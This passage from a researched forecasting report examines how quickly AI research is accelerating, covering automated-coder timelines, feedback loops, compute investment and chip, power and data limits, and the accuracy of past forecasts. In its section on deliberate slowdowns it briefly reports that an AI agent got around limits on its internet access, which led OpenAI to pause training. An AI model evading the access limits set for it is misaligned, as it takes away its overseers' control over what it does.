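If training compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve much more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure in the table above is about 3.5 because methods make up a smaller share of the old total there. She widens her range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

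Researchers' labour is itself only one ingredient of better methods, because someone has to test the ideas on chips. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

Rate of improvement = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must rise fourfold to make methods improve twice as fast, and ninefold to make them improve three times as fast.

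Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, each new improvement takes more work, and labour has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10x. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is much better than having ten times as many colleagues, because colleagues have to coordinate.

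| What speeds up | By how much | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8x | Anthropic's records, compared with 2024 |
| Researchers' productivity | about 12x | Staff self-reports |
| Researchers' labour | about 10x | Cotra's calculation |
| Improvement of methods | 2x to 3x | Cotra's calculation |
| Overall capability | about 2x | METR |

Cotra finds it surprising how well her 10x matches the staff's 12x. The match is less impressive because the required labour speedup depends on the weights given to labour and experiments. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to speed up about 6x with equal weights, about 16x if labour has one-third of the weight, and about 4x if it has two-thirds. Nobody has publicly measured these weights at Anthropic, so a self-reported figure anywhere between 4x and 16x could have looked like confirmation. Cotra works at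 METR but took no part in the study, and she relied on the public version of METR's report without seeing the redacted evidence.

### What Anthropic measures and admits

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the figure depends on an AI system's judgment of how much AI contributes.

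Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast. Extending them in a straight line has Claude leading half of the work by February 2027, while an S-curve, which is more natural for a share that can't exceed 100%, moves that date to October 2026. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the company's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the research in mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated at the end of 2027. The share of tasks Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much it contributes to progress, because if it leads the easiest quarter of the work, people may still be doing nearly everything that determines how good the next model is.

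Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. If that happens, Anthropic has committed to strengthening its security and monitoring its own AI development more closely.

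In August, Anthropic said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2." 80,000 Hours reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, but the error bars are too wide to distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

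Anthropic has since reached much the same view. In its share-sale documents, it first warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, it states in a later filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stands against the policy.

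The admission is fairly credible because it creates expensive obligations. But a company selling shares also has something to gain from telling investors that its product is now good enough to improve itself.

### How far away is the automated coder?

Lifland and colleagues estimate when an automated coder will arrive from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up multiplier and extrapolate the doublings of the result until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder.

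In symbols, if *U* is today's uplift, *R* the uplift required and *D* the doubling time in months:

Months to go = *D* × log₂((*R* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1))

Suppose AI makes engineers twice as fast today (an uplift of 2x), uplift minus one doubles every five months, and an automated coder needs an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting in November 2026, the automated coder would arrive in August 2028.

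The other rows change the inputs:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift required | Time to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| 1.5x | 5 months | 20x | 26 months |
| 3x | 5 months | 20x | 16 months |
| 2x | 4 months | 20x | 17 months |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 10x | 16 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 50x | 28 months |
| 3x | 4 months | 10x | 9 months |
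| 1.5x | 8 months | 50x | 53 months |

The required uplift is the least certain input, since no company has ever had an AI it valued above its whole engineering staff. But raising it from 20x to 50x adds only seven months. The doubling time matters more because every step of the calculation depends on it. Raising it from five months to eight adds over a year.

Estimates of today's uplift depend on the source. If the 12x that Anthropic's staff report were the right input, the automated coder would be four months away. Few people who work with these systems seem to expect that, which is a good reason not to put survey answers straight into the formula. Small uplifts are also hard to use. In a busy office, it would be almost impossible to tell an uplift of 1.1x from one of 1.3x, but uplift minus one is three times as large in the second case, which brings the automated coder eight months closer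 at this doubling time.

Even the slowest row ends in spring 2031, at the near edge of the five-to-ten-year window. So if uplift grows exponentially, the inputs make little difference to a ten-year forecast. The forecast depends far more on whether the growth is exponential at all. If uplift instead rose by a fixed 1x every five months, going from 2x to 20x would take seven and a half years, and the automated coder would arrive in 2034.

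There is good reason to doubt that uplift will keep growing exponentially until it reaches 20x. If an engineer spends 40% of the working day writing code and the rest on meetings, design and finding out what other people need, an AI that writes code instantly makes that engineer only 1.7 times as fast. To reach 20x, AI has to remove 95% of the time the whole job takes, including time spent on the parts where it is currently weakest. Uplift could therefore rise quickly while AI takes over the coding and then stall for a while. It could also jump if AI becomes able to do the last few human tasks at about the same time, but the very uneven success rates of OpenAI's agents suggest that it won't master them all at once.

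### When would acceleration sustain itself?

An automated coder would make research faster, but that alone wouldn't make progress keep accelerating. For acceleration to sustain itself, each gain in AI has to produce a next gain at least as large. A simple invented model shows why. Every round of AI development (a new generation of models, say) starts from the gain made in the previous round, and nothing comes in from outside:

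| Next gain as a multiple of the last | Gains in the first four rounds | Gain in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 | 5.2 |

The process dies out if the multiple is below 1 and continues at a constant pace if it is exactly 1. If the multiple is above 1, the process accelerates until something else stops it. People call this an intelligence explosion.

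In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. The doubling that METR reported two months later is compatible with that finding.

For example, suppose the loop has a multiple of 0.5, so each round's gain produces half as much gain in the next, and new chips and staff add a gain of 1 every round. The total gain per round climbs towards 2, which is double what the chips and staff would produce alone. The loop is still far too weak to keep itself going, and if the outside growth stops, the gains fall to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. A company in this position would see everything METR saw, including a large contribution from AI, but would still need investors to pay for more chips and staff.

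So a high current speed doesn't show whether the loop is above or below the threshold. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly sees METR's report as strong evidence that AI will automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then run away. He asks whether the loop could accelerate with a fixed amount of compute, and breaks it into three stages.

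Better models provide more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in Anthropic's scores coincided with a very large rise in the useful work its models did.

A shortage of chips for experiments could prevent extra AI labour from producing more research. Some economists hold that when one input grows much faster than another, the slower one limits how fast output can grow. On a strong version of that view, extra AI labour should have made little difference without faster growth in compute. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out this strong version, though he accepts that a shortage could still appear later, if AI labour grows much further and the supply of chips doesn't keep up. His argument depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the doubling.

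Finally, more research has to produce better models even as the easy ideas run out. Davidson has become only slightly more optimistic about this. Part of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, an unusually rich source of improvements, and researchers may not find another like it.

Davidson points out that the acceleration matters even if AI didn't cause it. If progress sped up and AI labour wasn't the reason, ordinary research must have been more productive than expected, which also makes the feedback loop stronger. Only someone who denies that progress sped up can avoid revising their estimate of at least one link in the loop.

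METR found no significant obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, after looking at limits including ideas, data, training compute and compute for experiments. But it says its view changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in its current one. Twelve months is also a small part of a ten-year forecast. Cotra takes a more alarming view, pointing out that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up compounds on the last, leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Davidson thinks the evidence is still inconclusive. His view fits what METR published better, since a year of faster progress at one company can't show what the next gain will be once current methods stop yielding improvements.

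Even if the loop stays below the threshold, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. How long that speed-up lasts could still depend on investment. Some algorithms show their advantage only in models much larger than today's. If much of the remaining progress comes from such algorithms, automated researchers would have to wait for new data centres.

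## Can investment keep growing for five to ten years?

Automated researchers would still need chips, and most early forecasts assume that companies will buy many more chips every year. Spending can probably keep growing at close to its recent pace until about 2028, and perhaps until 2030, but it can't do so for ten years.

### Where growth of 3.5-fold a year leads

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still shows the cost of training the largest models rising 3.5-fold a year. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found slower growth of two- to threefold a year and expected the largest models to cost over $1 billion by 2027. A cost of $500 million in 2026 is roughly consistent with their projection, but any starting figure is an estimate because developers rarely publish what a training run costs.

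The table assumes this figure grows 3.5-fold a year and compares it with OpenAI's revenue. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), the company expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. The table applies that rate to every year, including those after 2030.

| Year | Cost of one training run | OpenAI's revenue |
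|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.5 billion | $36 billion |
| 2028 | $6 billion | $112 billion |
| 2030 | $75 billion | $350 billion |
| 2032 | $920 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2033 | $3.2 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

In 2033, a single run would cost more than the company's revenue. Its cost would also pass 1% of world output that year, if output is about $120 trillion today and grows 5% a year. By 2037, it would exceed total world output.

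The growth rate matters more than the starting cost. If a training run already costs $1 billion, each of these dates comes only about seven months earlier. If the cost grows 2.5-fold a year, the middle of Cottier and colleagues' range, a run would cost 1% of world output in 2035.

In practice the limit would come sooner, because a company can't spend all its revenue on one training run when it also has to serve customers, pay staff and run experiments. If OpenAI can spend at most a tenth of its revenue on a run, it would reach the limit in 2029.

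Chips would run out at about the same time. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest training runs was using about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips. The computing power of those chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, while the amount used by the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold, so the share roughly doubles each year. At that rate, it would reach 100% around 2031.

### Cash and debt

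Until 2026 the big technology companies paid for their data centres mostly with cash from their operations. Epoch AI found that from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while cash from operations grew about 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

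Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis in which the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects from January to September and generated $542.9 billion in cash. This was the first time since 2011 that their spending exceeded their cash. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over.

Two of the companies reached that point well before Epoch AI's trend lines projected. Free cash flow, in the last column, is the cash from operations left after capital expenditure. The quarterly figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report.

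| Company | When the trends put free cash flow at zero | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Some of Alphabet's cash shortfall was temporary. It paid a $5.2 billion EU fine during the quarter and built up stocks of the AI chips it sells. But it would have been short of cash even without the fine, and the quarter before had brought its first shortfall in 22 years as a public company.

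A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over the server's life in its accounts. All five companies are profitable, and they can also borrow. LaC News24 reports that they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and that Meta plans to sell $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

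Borrowing can cover a gap of this size for a few years, but if both trends continued, capital expenditure would be about five times the cash from operations by late 2031, and borrowing couldn't cover that. If the companies could spend only what they earned, and earnings grew 23% a year, their capital expenditure would rise 2.8-fold in five years instead of 14-fold.

Much therefore depends on whether the new data centres make cash grow faster, and there are signs that they do. Cash from operations rose 29% in the first nine months of 2026, somewhat above its trend. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), third-quarter cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google, and Amazon's chief executive expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% would still be well short of 70%.

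Shareholders have started to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after it reported results, their largest one-day fall ever, although its cloud business had just doubled. The company still plans to spend more in 2027.

Oracle already expects its capital expenditure to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it hopes to pay for its growth without outside money, according to the Taiwanese news article *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026). The rating agency S&P, which 王 cites, expects six large data-centre builders (the five plus SpaceX) to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. They could recover because revenue catches up with spending or because spending levels off, but only the second would slow the growth in computing power.

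### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

OpenAI raised its spending plan repeatedly in 2026. In February it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*) reports that a company presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion.

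The $856 billion is slightly more than the $840 billion in revenue OpenAI expects from 2026 to 2030. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* adds $262 billion in other costs, which leaves $278 billion for investors to provide. If revenue were 20% below plan and spending stayed the same, investors would have to provide about $446 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and could run out of that money in 2028.

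Even after two large increases, OpenAI's plan implies that its compute spending will grow far more slowly after 2026 than it did that year. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. To spend $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, it would need to raise its budget by a factor of about 1.6 a year, reaching about $370 billion in 2030. The February plan implies a factor of about 1.45.

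Anthropic has signed contracts on a similar scale. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its commitments at $441 billion. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a New York Times count of $807 billion over the coming decade. That count is higher because it includes agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

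Anthropic's compute bill was running at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter. If it kept growing fourfold a year, as Epoch AI says it has been, Anthropic would spend the full $807 billion covered by its contracts in about two and a half years. Those contracts are meant to last a decade, so they allow for much slower growth unless the company signs many more.

OpenAI and Anthropic will probably sign more agreements, since companies commit to what they can justify at the time and both developers' plans have grown with their revenue. Their current plans are best read as a lower estimate that assumes no big surprises in demand. The plans could also prove too high, because OpenAI has to find the money and some of Anthropic's agreements may lapse.

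### Power

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Computing power at the largest site would then be growing about 2.2-fold a year, less than half the rate for training compute so far.

Developers can make up the difference by spreading a training run across several sites, which also means that no single local grid has to supply all the electricity. Epoch AI expected this to become more common. It estimated that the power demand of frontier AI would grow about 2.1-fold a year and that all AI data centres would use around 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030. The world can generate that much, but it is difficult to get several gigawatts to a particular place by a particular date.

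Such delays are already affecting spending. Microsoft planned to spend about $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late. Broadcom, which is building OpenAI's first chip, has warned that land, electricity and buildings will determine when the chips come into use, according to the Chinese article *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”* by 鲍 and 张.

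### Chips and memory

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much performance as a year earlier, so spending on the chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year. That is almost exactly the growth rate of the big companies' capital expenditure, as expected if most of the money goes to the same kinds of equipment.

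If spending on chips grew only as fast as cash from operations, the computing power sold would grow about 1.8-fold a year. The largest training runs could grow faster than that for a while by using a larger share of the chips, but not for ten years.

In the short run, both money and supply limit how many chips companies can buy. 鲍 and 张 report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says supply can meet only about 70% of demand. They say the parts that could delay deliveries include wafers, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip) and the bases on which manufacturers mount the chips. Huang profits when customers fear missing out, so he may overstate the shortage. Even if his figure is right, the shortage is mild by this industry's standards. At 2.5-fold annual growth, supply would reach today's demand in about five months, though demand would have risen by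 then.

In the longer term, chips could stop improving. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50-fold improvement. At 1.49-fold a year, that would take almost ten years, so chips probably won't reach this limit within the forecast window, although engineering problems could arise sooner.

### Data

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the amount used in training has grown about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates the stock of public text at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens (word fragments). If that growth continues, a single training run could use all of this text before 2030.

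Images, video and audio might increase the usable public data tenfold or more. At 2.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase would last only about 2.3 years. Models may also learn less from video than from the same volume of text.

Models can also generate training data themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is estimated to have started R1's reasoning training with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model produced trillions of tokens of attempts. A computer can keep the successful attempts and discard the rest. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year.

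Developers can use synthetic data to make up for a shortage of text, but this takes more computing power because a model has to generate and check each example. That suits developers with a lot of money. Synthetic data works best where answers are easy to check, so a shortage of human-written data would probably slow progress most in work that needs judgement. Epoch AI also points out that a model can generate only the kind of thing it has already learned to produce, which may not include some important abilities.

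### Larger projects take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that spending on compute would slow even if no single resource ran out. A company that wants ten times as much computing power can't just order it, because beyond a certain size, someone has to build new infrastructure before the order can be filled.

| What a developer has to do | Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
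| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using the result.

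Investors don't know whether a thousandfold increase in compute would pay off, so they would rather fund a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. When each increase takes longer, they wait longer for that evidence, and the accumulated delays slow growth. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

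The weak point is the assumption that investors wait to see returns before investing more. In 2026 they mostly didn't. OpenAI roughly tripled its compute budget, and at the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments for equipment and services whose returns nobody can yet observe. Companies that order the next data centre before the last one opens avoid part of the delay. Construction can also be quick, as when xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a gigawatt-scale site still takes about two years.

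Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be smaller than its main estimate. The physical part of the argument is harder to dispute. If the industry needs new chip factories to grow in 2031, someone has to commit to building them in 2026 or 2027, when the big companies are running out of spare cash for the first time in 15 years.

### The case for growth until 2030

Epoch AI was more optimistic in *AI in 2030*. It examined investment, data, chips and power, and found nothing that would clearly stop training compute from growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, which would have taken the biggest AI cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years.

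The chips for such a run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US output. Epoch AI thought developers could justify this because their revenue was roughly tripling each year and, at that rate, would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Companies had also committed to the clusters they would need until 2028. The most likely causes of a break in the trend were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI that automates research, which would speed up growth.

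Events since then have mostly supported this case. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than threefold a year, and planned capital expenditure for 2026 rose during the year. OpenAI now plans for $350 billion of revenue in 2030, which alone would match what Epoch AI had in mind for the industry.

The two Epoch AI analyses conflict less than they seem to. The argument about building times applies to a company's total computing power. Training runs can grow faster than that total for a time by using a larger share of it, and Epoch AI thought this could keep them growing fivefold a year for another one to two years. The analyses also address different questions: *AI in 2030* examines what is feasible if investors remain willing, while the other examines how willing they will be. Together they suggest that growth to 2028 is likely and growth to 2030 is possible. Neither offers a reason to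 expect the same growth rate after 2030, when the easy gains from using a larger share will be gone.

### What a slowdown would do to the task horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a two-part model to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer task horizons.

The first says that a model's task horizon depends only on the effective compute used to train it:

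Task horizon = F(*A* × *C*)

*C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of the methods, and F is some function that the data have to reveal.

The second part puts into symbols the earlier point that better methods come from experiments and get harder to find:

Growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

*E* is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. If *E* stayed fixed, *A* would keep rising but more and more slowly, because *A* is also in the denominator. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, *E* has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Over time, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.

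From 2019 to 2025 both compute and the task horizon grew at steady exponential rates. In the model, that can happen only if F is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the task horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also take constant shares of the compute, the result is very simple:

Growth rate of the task horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

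If compute grows half as fast, the task horizon grows half as fast too.

By the paper's rough values, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the task horizon about 2.8 times as long. If a developer has ten times as much compute for both training and experiments, the experiments eventually make its methods about nine times as efficient. Effective compute then rises almost 90-fold, and the task horizon becomes 7 to 8 times as long. When compute grows fourfold a year, the task horizon doubles about every 7 months, which matches METR's long-run trend. The doubling time lengthens to about 14 months when compute grows twofold a year.

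Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods for models of several sizes, so differences in performance should come from compute alone. If the power law holds, plotting performance against compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope. The results came close, with one shared slope explaining 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size.

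This is little more than a sanity check, because the researchers estimated most of the task horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them. The lines also flattened slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week task horizon by an estimated seven years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025, in their forecast. In those projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. With this slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at the old rate. For 80% success, the delay would be longer, at seven years, because more of the progress needed would have to happen after 2028.

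OpenAI has since raised its spending plan, so these dates are probably too late. But the new plan still implies a slowdown. If spending grows 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, compute grows 2.3-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. In the model, that cuts the growth rate of the task horizon by about 40%, so a doubling time of four months would become about seven months.

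The model's biggest assumption is that researchers' labour, human or AI, never limits progress. Adding human staff to the model made little difference. Whitfill and colleagues found that halving the growth of compute then slowed the task horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model doesn't account for AI taking over research and speeding it up without more chips, which METR's findings at Anthropic suggest is already happening to some degree. The model is therefore more useful as a forecast of what happens if AI's help with research stays modest. In that case, there is good reason to expect that dates after 2030 depend heavily on money.

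### Why the chance of a milestone may fall after 2030

Several forecasters conclude from this that AGI is fairly likely to arrive soon, but that if it hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it may take a very long time.

Imagine a forecaster who has no idea how much effective compute a milestone needs. They think it equally likely to need any number of further doublings from 0 to 40. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example, effective compute doubles 3.9 times a year, so each year covers almost a tenth of the range and brings a chance of nearly 10% that the milestone arrives. Suppose this continues from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. By then the milestone has a 39% chance of having arrived. What happens next depends on spending:

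| After 2030 | Doublings a year | Chance in each later year | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 3.9 | 10% | Early 2032 | Early 2036 |
| Spending stays flat, methods improve as before | 2.1 | 5% | Early 2033 | Late 2040 |
| Spending stays flat, methods slow down too | 0.8 | 2% | Mid-2036 | Mid-2056 |

The chance by the end of 2030 is the same in every row. The expected date moves by one to four years, but the date by which the chance reaches 90% moves by up to 20 years. A slowdown in spending mainly extends the late end of the forecast.

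In December 2025, Lifland gave a 40% probability that the automated coder would arrive in the five years to mid-2032, and spread the next 40% over more than half a century. Two people can therefore share an expected date of 2032 but give very different probabilities that the automated coder will arrive by 2050.

In most fields, a prediction that fails by a year or two moves back by a year or two. This argument implies that a forecaster who reaches 2031 without the milestone and with flat budgets should move the expected date back by much more, because the search would be slower without growing budgets.

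The drop after 2030 may be less sharp than in the table. Spending could level off gradually, and flat spending at 2030 levels would still pay for very large experiments each year. Some breakthroughs might not need more compute. And if AI can do most of the research by then, progress could continue without a growing budget (see the previous section). The argument for a drop is strongest if compute is the main driver of progress. If AGI instead requires a new idea, there is less reason to expect the chance of AGI to fall after 2030, but also less reason to expect AGI before then.

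### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies can also choose to slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned run until the end of that month. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to its share-sale documents, as reported by The Indian Express.

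Pauses of a few weeks hardly matter to a ten-year forecast, but longer ones would, and some industry leaders now say they want them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September arguing that the industry must pace its development. But Anthropic won't slow down alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus, finds that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside it, but treats everything else as something the whole industry has to do together. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI, a belief that leaves it little room to stop.

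A slowdown would push back the forecast dates further if companies stopped building data centres than if they only paused training. Companies that kept building during a pause would have more chips when they resumed training and could make up some of the lost time. If they stopped building, long construction times would extend the delay well beyond the pause. Safety concerns can also reduce investment without any pause. Altman gave them as his reason for not listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, which rules out one source of the money the company's plan needs.

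The AI Futures Project leaves all of this out of its latest dates, because it assumes that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Its dates are estimates of how fast AI could advance, which is what someone deciding whether a slowdown is needed needs to know. A hospital or government that wants to know what will happen has to add its own estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last, and any such estimate makes the expected date later.

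## How accurate have past forecasts been, and how far can a trend be extended?

AI forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. The biggest formal forecasting exercises of the early 2020s underestimated progress, while bold public predictions about the year or two ahead have mostly overestimated it.

### The 2022 tournament was too slow

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasting threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have answers so far. Four of those were about how well AI would do on specific tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

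| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same models improved on all four tests, so the forecasters' error was closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones. If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

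The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

They also badly underestimated spending. The experts, who gave a higher figure than the superforecasters, expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $60 million, which was already Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. The two groups' ranges implied that spending would then grow by 6% to 20% a year, but it has grown about 3.5-fold a year.

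Hadshar quotes the forecasters' reasons in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years, technology companies were cutting their budgets, and a DeepMind result suggested there wasn't enough text to train much larger models. One team wondered whether the recent spending had just been researchers showing off. All of this was reasonable to think in October 2022, but none of it was a good guide to the next two years.

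The institute's later expert panel also underestimated progress. It expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, but models reached 33%.

However, the list of known mistakes is somewhat biased toward forecasts that were too slow, because when an event has no fixed deadline, those are proved wrong first. A forecast of an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 was proved wrong in 2025, but a forecast of AGI in 2030 can't be shown to be too early until 2031. Questions about a benchmark score on a set date don't have this bias, and the tournament's forecasters underestimated the scores on those as well.

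### Steep trends and familiar distances were too fast

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would have multiplied training compute by about 200,000. Epoch AI estimates fourfold to fivefold growth a year, which would multiply it by about 1,000 to 3,000 over five years. Extending OpenAI's trend to 2023 would therefore have overestimated training compute by a factor of roughly 65 to 200.

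The trend was based on six years of data, but it was too expensive to continue. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, spending has to rise about eightfold a year to stay on the trend. One team in the 2022 tournament calculated the cost of staying on an earlier trend of this kind. The largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3. By 2023 or 2024, the cost would have reached around $200 billion, more than the budget of any technology company.

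The team was right that the steep trend had ended, but it then concluded that costs had "flattened out", and the flat trend lasted even less time than the steep one.

Forecasts of human-level AI have a long history of being too early. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed decades of these predictions in 2012 and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years away. Moravec's 1988 prediction fits this pattern, since he forecast human-level AI for 2010, 22 years later. This range is convenient for forecasters because the date is soon enough to excite people, but few will remember to check the prediction when it arrives.

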